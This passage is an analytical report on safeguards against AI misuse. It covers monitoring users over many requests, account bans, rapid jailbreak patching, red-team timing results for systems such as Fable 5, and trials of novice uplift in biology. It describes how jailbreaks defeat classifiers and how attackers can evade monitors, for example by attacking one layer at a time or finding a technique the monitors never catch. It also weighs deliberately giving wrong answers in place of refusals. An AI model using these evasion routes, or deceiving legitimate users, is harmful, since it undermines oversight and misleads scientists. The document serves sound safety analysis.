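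The full set of seven also refused 83 of 100 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with the 60 expected from testing each safeguard separately. The gap arises partly because some safeguards alter what the model sees, which causes refusals that no safeguard causes alone. These figures apply to one weak model and one set of safeguards, and a second type of attack got past the best classifier 19% of the time. But they are a good reason to test the assembled system instead of multiplying the scores of its parts. Alotaibi and Ahmed also note that other researchers have, in tests, defeated layered pipelines by attacking one layer at a time.

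### Catching someone over many requests

A monitor that misses most harmful requests can still be useful if the attacker has to make many of them. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, an essay from the period of GPT-4 and Claude 2, uses this idea in a plan to prevent biological attacks. The developer removes biology from its main model's training data and offers a separate biology model, at a higher price, to people who have proved their identity. Several AI monitors score each request and answer, and human experts read the most suspicious. If the experts find evidence of a planned attack, the developer permanently bans the user and tells the FBI. The developer also permanently bans users who attempt a jailbreak.

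Suppose the experts can read only one request in a thousand, and a skilled attacker is careful enough that the monitors have only a 5% chance of picking out each of his harmful requests. If he needs 100 requests, the chance that all of them escape notice is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. On average, the developer catches him after about twenty requests.

The plan also reduces users' privacy. If the monitors flagged legitimate requests at random at the same rate of one in a thousand, a biologist who sent 100 of them would have almost a 10% chance that a stranger read at least one. The plan is tolerable only because flagged requests go to a human reader instead of triggering an automatic ban.

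The essay considers the objection that more than 200 people might try. At 0.6% each, 200 attempts would let through 1.2 people on average, and the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 70%, which is far too high for a catastrophe. Redwood Research replies that the developer can change its safeguards as attempts accumulate. The developer could commit in advance to closing the service, or making detection much more reliable, once more than three FBI investigations into such attempts are open.

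The reply is convincing if detection is quick. When attempts come one after another, the chance that anyone succeeds before the fourth catch is only about 2%. If 200 people start on the same day, the monitors should flag about ten of them on their first request. The weak point is the delay before human review, since someone who sends all 100 requests in an afternoon may finish before an expert has read any. Suspending users with many flagged requests while they wait for review, as the essay suggests, would help.

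A reliable way of evading the monitors weakens the argument more, because the 99.4% figure assumes that each request carries an independent 5% chance of catching the attacker. Suppose one attacker in ten has a technique that the monitors never detect, and the rest are caught slightly more often, so that the average catch rate is still 5% per request. The share who complete 100 requests then rises from 0.6% to about 10%, or roughly 20 people out of 200. The rule about investigations doesn't catch these people either, because an investigation starts only after a monitor flags a user.

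Redwood Research accepts that the plan fails against someone who can consistently fool both the model and its monitors. It hopes that finding such a technique takes many tries, and that the developer will ban the attacker during the search. It would also vary the monitors, for example by using different underlying models, showing some of them only part of a conversation and choosing at random which ones check a request. Yang's judges had much in common, so variety among language models may help less than Redwood assumes. Redwood proposes a direct check, in which a red team of biologists and language-model experts should face a very high chance of detection if it makes about 50 varied harmful requests. If each request independently had a 5% chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one of 50 would be 92%, which may not be high enough.

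The logic also weakens quickly when an attacker needs fewer answers.

| Harmful requests needed | Chance of catching the attacker first, at 5% per request |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 30 | 79% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

To keep a 99.4% chance of catching someone who needs only ten requests, the monitors would have to catch 40% of requests instead of 5%. The essay's author doubts that between one and thirty very good answers would help an attacker much, but calls this a possible crux. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) makes a similar assumption. It concentrates on attackers who need dozens of answers over weeks or months, because non-experts carrying out a long project are likely to keep running into problems. It acknowledges that protection is weaker if a little guidance is enough, and that someone might get a useful plan quickly and carry it out without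 AI.

Monitoring for cybercrime can be less reliable than monitoring for biological misuse, but it has to be cheaper. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so Redwood Research argues that AI adds to the harm mainly by making their labour cheaper, unless it becomes vastly better than they are. A developer that wants to keep the damage below $100 million might be able to tolerate up to 100,000 criminal requests, at about $1,000 of damage each, whereas a few hundred might be too many in biology. Monitoring has to be cheaper because the main model needs programming skills, so every request has to be checked. If checking every user's identity is impractical, the developer can estimate the total damage and introduce identity checks when it passes a limit. This approach makes sense for fraud and routine intrusion, but not for an attack on a power grid.

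### Blocks and bans

Refusal training and blocking classifiers stop a request but leave the user free to send another. Bans, identity checks and reports to the police affect the user beyond that request. A casual misuser who would have given up after a refusal loses little more from a ban, but a determined adversary can lose much more.

Account bans get most of their effect from the identity checks required to open a new account. Suppose an attacker finds a jailbreak by trial and error after 300 failures of two minutes each. If the safeguards only block, the search takes him ten hours, and he learns something from each refusal about what to try next. If one failure in twenty also leads to a ban, he loses fifteen accounts. Replacing them adds only fifteen minutes if a new account takes a minute to open, but if each one requires another person's identity documents and ten hours of work, the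 whole search takes 160 hours.

A report to the police can do more than delay an attacker. Opening a new account doesn't undo it, and an investigation can reach parts of a plot that don't involve AI, such as the purchase of equipment.

Defeating these measures also takes different methods from defeating AI classifiers, since wording that fools a language model won't satisfy a passport check. That makes them good candidates for an independent layer, though they are only partly independent. Bans and reports, unlike an identity check at sign-up, depend on detection, so a technique that hides a request from the monitors also prevents them.

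Wrongly banning or reporting a user is more serious than wrongly blocking a request. A blocked user can rephrase the question, while a banned one loses the service and a reported one may have to deal with the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process in which a human reviewer follows up an automated flag by looking at the surrounding conversation. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. OpenAI tells the police only when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

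When a company's threshold for reporting a user to the police is higher than its threshold for a ban, a dangerous user may only lose an account. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user after an automated flag and a human review, but did not tell the police because it saw no credible and imminent planning. In February 2026 the same person carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The ban had not kept the attacker off ChatGPT. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to the Canadian government that the company had discovered the attacker's second account only after the police released the name, and that it would now report the first account under its revised rules. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes claims that company executives overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies. A report might not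 have prevented the shooting.

Clymer and colleagues use a separate test to measure how much time a ban adds, then add that time for each ban in their main red-team test. If a tester spends 30 hours and would have lost four accounts, and the team testing the identity checks needs six hours to replace each account, the recorded evasion time is 54 hours.

The separate test needs repeating only when the identity checks change. But testers can't legally buy stolen documents, so experts have to estimate how much faster a criminal would be. Like the uplift model, the penalty leaves out fear of the police, so 54 hours is probably too low for a frightened novice.

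### Rapid patching

A developer can also shorten the time a jailbreak keeps working. *Rapid Response* (2024) proposed waiting for a new jailbreak to appear, using a language model to generate many variations of it, and retraining a safeguard on them. In its tests, doing this with only a few examples substantially reduced the success of both the observed jailbreaks and unfamiliar ones, but modestly increased refusals of harmless requests.

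Anthropic tried the method on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-team attacks. It split them by date, trained on variations of the older half and tested on the newer half, where the attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days. On one set of advanced biology questions, false positives rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. A developer that patches every week without correcting for this increase could end up blocking many ordinary biology questions.

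If a developer patches universal jailbreaks quickly enough, an attacker has to keep finding new ones. Suppose an attacker needs sixty answers and takes seven hours to find a universal jailbreak. If it keeps working, he needs only those seven hours. If the developer patches each jailbreak after three answers, he needs twenty jailbreaks and 140 hours, assuming each is as hard to find as the first. A small change to the old jailbreak might work instead, so training on variations is important.

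An ordinary red-team test can miss this effect because a tester with a universal jailbreak can make every harmful request on the list in one sitting, before any patch arrives. A real novice has to stop and do the physical work between questions. Clymer and colleagues correct for this by applying a patch every 24 hours or after three successful requests, whichever comes first. If testers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer can give several testers variations of one jailbreak and see how long each variation lasts.

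Anthropic expected in 2025 that, with its monitoring and patching in place, an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. That is a serious obstacle for a novice who needs advice throughout a two-month project, because such a jailbreak would be available for at most 6 to 12 days. Someone who needs only one afternoon of answers can wait for a day when a jailbreak works.

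The developer must also learn that a jailbreak exists. Casual misusers mostly rely on published ones, which the developer can find just as easily, so quick patching should stop many of them. A determined adversary who discovers a new one has good reason to keep it secret. Anthropic pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks and watches black markets for others. It thinks an attacker is unlikely to find one well before all the people searching for rewards or publicity do. That may be true of a novice, but relying on others to find the jailbreak first is a weaker defence against an expert who needs only a few answers and can get them before anyone else finds it.

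## What red-team tests show about the effort safeguards demand

Most estimates of how long it takes to find a jailbreak come from red teams. Their published results range from success in ten minutes to failure after 3,000 hours. This is partly because safeguards vary a lot, but the tests also differ in what counts as success, what tools the testers have and when they stop.

### The UK government's timed tests

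In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published how long its experts, posing as attackers, needed to find a universal jailbreak for each AI system. They have found one for every system they tested. In one comparison, they tried to get help with biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes to jailbreak, and the second took more than 7 hours, about forty times as long.

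The two times measure different kinds of work. On the first system, the expert took about ten minutes to find and exploit a publicly known weakness, which a casual misuser with a search engine might also manage. On the second, the expert took seven hours to develop a new jailbreak, but others wouldn't have to repeat that work once the jailbreak was shared. The improvement is still real, and it probably matters most for casual misusers, who can't copy a jailbreak until someone else develops it.

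Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work, gave more of the times.

| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart (biological misuse) | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Type of request, same model | About 10 minutes for other harmful requests | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Developer, recent models | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

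A developer could truthfully report that a model took five hours to jailbreak on one subject, even if it takes ten minutes on most others. The Institute explains that some safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, cover only one category of misuse, and that categories with few legitimate uses are easier to defend without annoying other users. Even within a category, some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. Open-weight models could be jailbroken about as quickly as the least protected closed models.

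More capable models aren't reliably harder to jailbreak. The Institute compared models' scores on difficult science questions with their resistance to attacks from a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan. The R² was 0.097, which means differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in robustness. The competition was separate from the timed tests and involved AI agents, so the figure doesn't show how capability affects the hours an expert needs. But it supports the Institute's view that strong safeguards come mainly from the effort developers put into them.

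### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers block requests and answers that would help someone build certain weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version, and they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. None found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer most of the test questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would.

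A public challenge followed, with eight questions about chemical weapons and a grader that showed participants each answer's score. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50.

The two results appear to conflict. If every hour of searching had the same chance of success, 3,000 hours without a success would be hard to reconcile with an average search time much below 1,000 hours. One explanation is that the second test was easier to pass. Its pass mark was below an unguarded model's average score on all eight questions, whereas the first test required a level of detail similar to an unguarded model's.

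The 50-hour average also includes only the people who succeeded. If the other 335 who passed the first question each spent five hours before giving up, the whole group would have spent 1,875 hours on four universal jailbreaks, or about 470 hours per jailbreak. That total excludes everyone who failed at the first question. Five hours is a guess, but almost any plausible guess gives a figure well above 50 hours per jailbreak.

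The share of testers who succeed and the time until the first jailbreak are useful for assessing different threats. A plotter who works alone and can't buy a jailbreak is in the same position as one of the 339 testers, and would most likely fail. Anyone willing to wait for someone else's jailbreak depends on the fastest tester, who needed about 33 hours. A developer that reports only the average for successful testers leaves out both numbers.

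The challenge also showed that a universal jailbreak could still take work to use. Participants who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth. On the sixth question they needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. A real attacker has no grader, and a novice in particular may not know whether an answer is right, so these figures probably understate the work. If each new question took three hours, a project with sixty questions would need 180 hours of evasion, far more than the original search.

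Pay affects how hard people look for jailbreaks. Anthropic calculates that a skilled tester who needs 50 hours would earn $520 an hour at the top rate of its later bounty, which is generous for someone who is certain to succeed. At 470 hours per jailbreak, the expected pay would be about $55 an hour, and a good security researcher can probably earn more elsewhere. If a bounty programme receives few reports, it could mean that the safeguards are strong or that the best people have found better-paid work.

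Neither test used the classifiers that Anthropic later deployed. Anthropic warned that the deployed version might be weaker because it was smaller and had to block fewer harmless requests. It ran both versions on a stored set of attacks that had worked in earlier testing. The version that had survived thousands of hours of red-teaming blocked 93.1% of them, and the deployed version blocked 98.3%. This is some reassurance against attackers who reuse old methods, but weaker evidence about attackers who invent new ones. Davies's team at the UK Institute did find several attacks on Constitutional Classifiers and helped Anthropic fix them.

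### Tests of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

By 2026, Anthropic had developed the approach further and extended it to computer crime. In Claude Fable 5, a small monitor checks the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a classifier, which helps determine whether to block it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes testing this system on realistic hacking tasks. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that it could attribute failures to the safeguards rather than to a lack of ability. It expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

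The table includes these tests and those in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which followed in September.

| Testers | Target | Effort | Incentive | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Rewards for jailbreaks | No universal jailbreak; two that each worked on one task |
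| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | Rewards, later hourly pay | No jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Government research | Answers to single questions within hours; some multi-step tasks later; no reliable completion of long tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mainly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days on one attack, about five more seeking a universal one | Work for Anthropic | One exploit for the Firefox browser and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
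| 10a Labs | Mainly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | Work for Anthropic | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | Work for Anthropic | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 prompts | Work for Anthropic | Nothing an attacker could use |

These results are strong, but it matters which model was tested. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it cited more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing that had produced no universal jailbreak. The public testers had spent those hours on Opus 4.8, an older model with the same classifier and a similar monitor. There was less evidence on Fable 5. If one submission in a thousand could succeed, there would be about a 14% chance that 2,000 submissions would all fail, and an attacker who made 2,000 more would have an 86% chance of succeeding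 at least once.

The bounty participants also lacked some advantages that a real attacker might have. Anthropic didn't give them access that would have let them automate attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. The public bounty averaged about one attempt every 36 seconds, so many of the 100,000 attempts were probably quick variations on the same idea. Its results may be better evidence about casual misusers than about someone who spends a week on one method.

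The UK Institute's result is the hardest to interpret. Its testers got answers to single questions about hacking within a few hours, faster than the seven hours in its earlier comparison, but the Institute warned that its times for Fable 5 don't measure the relative strength of the safeguards. The testers had little time and had to adapt their methods to long tasks that an AI agent carries out in many steps. Their work was unfinished when Anthropic released the model.

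Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic as saying that the US government, the UK Institute and other organisations had spent thousands of hours testing the models before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. The Institute's partial success doesn't contradict this, because Anthropic uses the term only for a jailbreak that unlocks most or all hacking tasks. A criminal would need one that broad to have an agent run a whole attack, but may not need it to get advice on a single step. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, also examined Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the center's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but did not report how many hours they spent or how often they succeeded in getting past them.

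People can disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak. Testers who time how long a jailbreak takes can avoid this dispute only if they agree beforehand on what counts as one.

Automated attackers give more repeatable results than people do. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 73% of a set of short hacking tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. In a revised version of the test, Fable 5.1 did about as well as Fable 5. Gray Swan's automated attacker questioned Fable 5.1 on 100 harmful subjects and 100 dual-use subjects, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. It got useful information on two of the dual-use subjects and none of the harmful ones.

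An independent study, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), covers a much wider range of misuse, with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and hundreds of thousands of automated attempts against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Three other models judged each apparent success by majority vote. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 resisted most attacks, but their remaining weaknesses were larger than the overall averages suggested.

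In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automated search may therefore let attackers replace some hours of expert work with computing power.

### Whether the answers are any good

The Institute notes that its comparison between 10 minutes and 7 hours measures compliance, not whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could follow them. In its wider testing, however, its universal jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

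Anthropic's public challenge scored each answer by how many of the expected technical details it contained. Across the eight questions, the average scores for passing jailbreaks totaled 69% of those for an unguarded model. The gap was widest on the sixth question, where jailbroken answers averaged 6.0 points and the unguarded model's averaged 9.6. On the second question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher. The 69% figure partly depends on where Anthropic set the pass mark, because participants usually moved on once they passed. An attacker whose life might depend on the missing details would have reason to keep trying for a more complete answer.

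Anthropic also tested whether one expert's jailbreak would help novices. It gave 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience up to 16 hours to plan how to obtain an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight also used an unguarded model Anthropic supplied for the trial, and eight used a guarded model with a tool that applied the jailbreak for them. Specialists graded the plans. The unguarded group did significantly better than the other two, but the difference between the jailbreak and internet groups was not statistically significant.

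The jailbreak seems to have removed much of the model's value, even though its users didn't have to find it and had an extra day because of technical problems. But with eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Anthropic also cautions against assuming that other jailbreaks damage answers as much. The time a red team takes to find a jailbreak is therefore more informative when testers also measure how much the jailbreak helps its users, ideally with people who resemble the expected attackers.

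### How well hours predict protection

Nearly all the timed tests used experts instead of novices. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a comparable attack, so an expert's time is a cautious estimate for a novice who has to invent a jailbreak, but not for one who copies it. It may also be too high for attackers who are better at jailbreaking than the testers, and it doesn't account for those who can keep working after a contract would have ended. 10a Labs' own methods had failed for about 20 hours when it stopped, so the time that success would have taken is unknown.

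The time an attack takes also depends on the testers' methods. Davies calls hours "a pretty rough metric" and says his team develops more sophisticated attacks each time defenders improve. A team that needs seven hours this year might have needed weeks with last year's methods. Rising times can therefore understate how much a developer has improved its safeguards, while a sudden fall may mean only that the testers have found a better method. To tell whether the safeguards or the attacks have changed, a team could try its new methods on an old system.

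The hours needed to find a jailbreak are also a poor measure of how much harm it enables. Anthropic's draft severity scale scores harm separately, along with the number of tasks a jailbreak unlocks, how easily an attacker can obtain it and how much work it takes to use. A technique that takes months of specialist work to find gets zero for how easily an attacker can obtain it, but the maximum once it is public. Anthropic also gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe before anyone else could find the flaw. Today, even if it took just as many hours to find, it would score zero overall because ordinary security scanners detect the flaw.

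Casual misusers mostly copy published jailbreaks, so whether a plain request or a copied jailbreak works on the day they try it is a much better measure of a safeguard against them than the number of hours an expert needs to break it. One of Anthropic's outside partners tested Fable 5 with single requests for help with hacking, both plain and combined with 30 public jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of them.

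That result doesn't extend to every kind of casual misuse. Anthropic also sent Fable 5 plain harmful requests in seven languages and across 16 areas of its usage policy. About 3% of the answers facilitated harm when testers used the model directly, and about 1.5% did with the standard instructions of Anthropic's consumer app. Fable 5's hacking classifiers don't cover fraud and scams without malware, although other safeguards may. A developer could measure how well it protects people from mass, low-level harm by tracking how many published jailbreaks still work in each category and how many days each one lasts.

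For determined adversaries, hours of effort are a more relevant measure, but a safeguard that takes many hours to break can still give little protection. In the earlier example, where adversaries are willing to spend an average of 500 hours, a jailbreak that takes 50 hours to find and then keeps working would leave about 90% of the risk that would exist without safeguards. Requiring effort for every new answer would reduce the risk more, so testers should report the time for each new answer separately from the time for the first jailbreak. They should also include everyone who gave up.

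Red-team reports could also include the number of failed attempts before each success. Anthropic says it aims to make the remaining jailbreaks slow and difficult enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. In the public bounty, testers found two working jailbreaks, about one for every 50,000 attempts, and neither was universal. If only one failed attempt in a thousand led to a ban, an attacker with that success rate would lose about fifty accounts before his first success. An attacker who spent the same number of hours but made only a few dozen attempts, because he prepared mostly on another system, might never lose an account.

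## Trials of what novices can do with AI help

Red-team tests measure how hard it is to get dangerous answers out of a model, but not what a novice could do with them. Friction aimed at novices does little to prevent a catastrophe unless an unguarded model can make them dangerous. If it can, the friction protects against a new group of attackers, and far more people lack biological training than have it. Researchers have tried to measure how much AI helps novices, known as uplift, by giving some novices AI and others only the internet.

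In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. It wasn't clear from such scores whether a novice could use the model to do laboratory work that would otherwise be beyond them, so a METR researcher and the research group Active Site ran a trial.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

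*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant could spend up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, working alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial doesn't cause disease. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to ask for. The AI group used the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers.

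The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. Growing cells came closest, with 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeding. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

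After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that success on a typical task of this kind was about 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimate for the whole core sequence was only 1.32, although a 40% gain on each task might be expected to compound over a sequence.

The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each step but one. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, calls the overall pattern a positive trend. With more time, the AI group might have turned its lead into more finished work. But the exception was the last step of assembling DNA, so AI may help people start a task without helping them past the hard point where others also get stuck.

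The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. It was planned around completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27% in a survey. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so it is somewhat better evidence against an effect that large.

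Of 77 people who had AI without safeguards, a free laboratory and eight weeks, 73 didn't complete the core tasks. This suggests that a casual misuser who gives up after an evening is very unlikely to get further, even if the model answers every question. In biology, then, friction helps prevent catastrophe only if it still works on people prepared to spend months.

### Written answers and plans

Novices gain much more from AI when the work is done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without science backgrounds spent two months alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and most did a single task, either with AI or with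 only the internet.

Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet to over 17% with AI. On a virology test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without it and 22.2% for experts using the internet. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. AI made a clear difference on seven of the eight sets, but not on a long virology problem. For that problem, the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so the internet group didn't have to find it, and some models had refused to help.

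Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, and conclude that safeguards hardly reduce this kind of use. The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes largely from software that read participants' written comments and may include people who had a problem but didn't mention it. Some of the questions tested ordinary research skills that a developer would have little reason to block. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under a stricter safety standard than its earlier models.

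They make the unusual suggestion that a plausible but wrong answer may stop a determined user more effectively than a refusal, because a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. The trial didn't compare the two. A developer that tried this would also give false information to every legitimate scientist it misjudged. After a refusal, those scientists could at least rephrase the question.

The UK AI Security Institute found a similar gain in planning. Non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet. The plausible range was 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a ratio of 4.7 would raise a 10% success rate to 34%, or a 40% success rate to 76%.

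The Institute scores protocols out of ten, and a protocol that scores below five lacks an essential component. To check the scoring, it had some of the AI-generated protocols tested in a laboratory. These tests are good evidence that the better protocols can work, but they don't show that the novices who wrote protocols could have carried them out. In separate internal studies, not yet published in full, the Institute found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with an AI model's help.

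### Why the results diverge

Putting the two early-2026 trials on the same scale shows how far apart they are.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-based biology problems | about 5% | over 17% | 4.2 |
| Growing cells in a laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.8 |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Part of the explanation is that the expert who writes an exam question has already worked out what matters and put it in the right terms, while a novice at a bench has to notice that something is wrong, describe it and judge the reply. Even with ready-made questions, novices using models often did worse than the models did alone. On one molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25.3%, while the best model scored 49.2% by itself.

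Mistakes also do more damage in a laboratory than in an exam, where a wrong answer only loses a mark. A novice who is certain of a wrong instruction may lose a week, and in Zhang and colleagues' study, participants with AI were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were completely certain. In Hong and colleagues' DNA assembly task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. The AI group sent in its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often.

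Some of the skill is hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial may simply have used AI badly, since 40% of the AI group never sent the models a photograph of their work. But heavier users weren't significantly more successful at growing cells. In the UK Institute's internal studies, people who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. The two findings may not conflict, because Hong and colleagues' estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit from heavier use. Success may also partly explain the heavier use in the Institute's studies, since someone whose experiment is going well has more to ask about.

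### Time, newer models and other crimes

The trial's 39 sessions totaled 156 hours. The determined adversaries in the earlier example were willing to spend 500 hours on average, and they could also study in the evenings, which the trial's rules prohibited. In other ways, the participants' work was easier than an attacker's would be. They didn't have to find a laboratory, buy materials without attracting attention or combine the separate tasks into one project, and some tasks were simpler than the real ones. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate or concluding that their participants could have completed a whole project.

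The models that novices used are now old. On the virology test where novices with 2025 models scored 27.7%, Claude Mythos 5 scored 56% by itself in June 2026, according to Anthropic. That increase is weak evidence of how novices would do in a laboratory, because models already outscored most virologists before the trial began, yet few participants who used them completed the core tasks. Progress on the specific errors that stopped participants would be more informative. In late 2025 the UK Institute also found that models struggled to design DNA constructs from start to finish, and Hong and colleagues mention newer biology tools that make far fewer errors in analysing sequences. If wrong sequences were the main obstacle, a model that reliably produced correct ones could raise completion rates suddenly, even after years of better exam scores had made little difference.

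The laboratory result isn't a good guide to computer crime, where an AI agent can perform many of the steps itself. By late 2025 the best models completed about half of the UK Institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from less than 9% two years earlier. They still had trouble with realistic attacks that require success at several stages, though models have improved a lot since then. These scores measure models working without a person, so they don't show how far a novice would get with their help. A novice would still have to choose a victim and turn access into money, but wouldn't need the manual skill or sterile equipment that laboratory work requires.

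Novices may need no further skill to do harm with scam messages and fake nudes, because the model produces the finished product. Blocking a teenager's request for a fake nude prevents the harm unless he gets the picture elsewhere, whereas blocking one biology question removes only a small part of what someone planning a biological attack needs.

### Help for people who already have skill

Most of Anthropic's newer evidence concerns trained people. The company admits it can't be sure that several of its models can give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, but it already treats them as if they can. It therefore concentrates on whether a model can replace expert researchers or substantially speed up their work, as MCNAIR explains in an outside review of the tests on Claude Mythos 5.1.

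Anthropic tested Mythos 5 in three small exercises with human participants. The two about weapons used an earlier version with its safeguards removed, and the one about protecting crops used the final model.

| Exercise | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic biological scenario | Five teams, each with a PhD biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user | None reported | Moderate to high uplift on most steps, by the teams' own account; every plan had critical gaps |
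| New chemical agent | Seven PhD chemists with the model | Three with only the internet | Significant uplift |
| Protecting crops from an engineered fungus | Six biologists, each paired with an AI expert | Three specialists against three generalists, all with the model | Two generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |

Some of these participants, whom Anthropic calls "non-experts", had doctorates and lacked only the particular specialty, so they had much more training than the novices in the laboratory trial. In the crop exercise, graders estimated that the teams' 16 hours of work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but no team worked without the model to provide a comparison. With three teams on each side, one unusually good generalist could have changed the ranking.

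When Anthropic repeated the crop exercise with Mythos 5.1, the two specialist teams came out slightly ahead of the three generalist teams, though graders couldn't reliably tell whose work was whose. The specialists noticed technical problems that were missing from the model's answers. In another test, Anthropic's own science fellows tried to design a harmful agent, and reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible. The fellows said they had to draw on their own expertise to ask useful questions. Anthropic also observed that people who know how to challenge the model catch its errors more often, while others carry those errors forward. This is consistent with the novices' results in the laboratory, and is a reason to expect a smaller gap between written plans and laboratory results for trained people.

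In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the model without safeguards could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams developing new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". It also concluded, with less confidence than for earlier models, that Mythos 5 couldn't yet replace most world-leading specialists. Its main reasons were that the model rarely had original ideas and tended to carry out flawed plans even after noticing the flaws. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states more bluntly that the model could give a malicious actor capabilities unavailable anywhere else.

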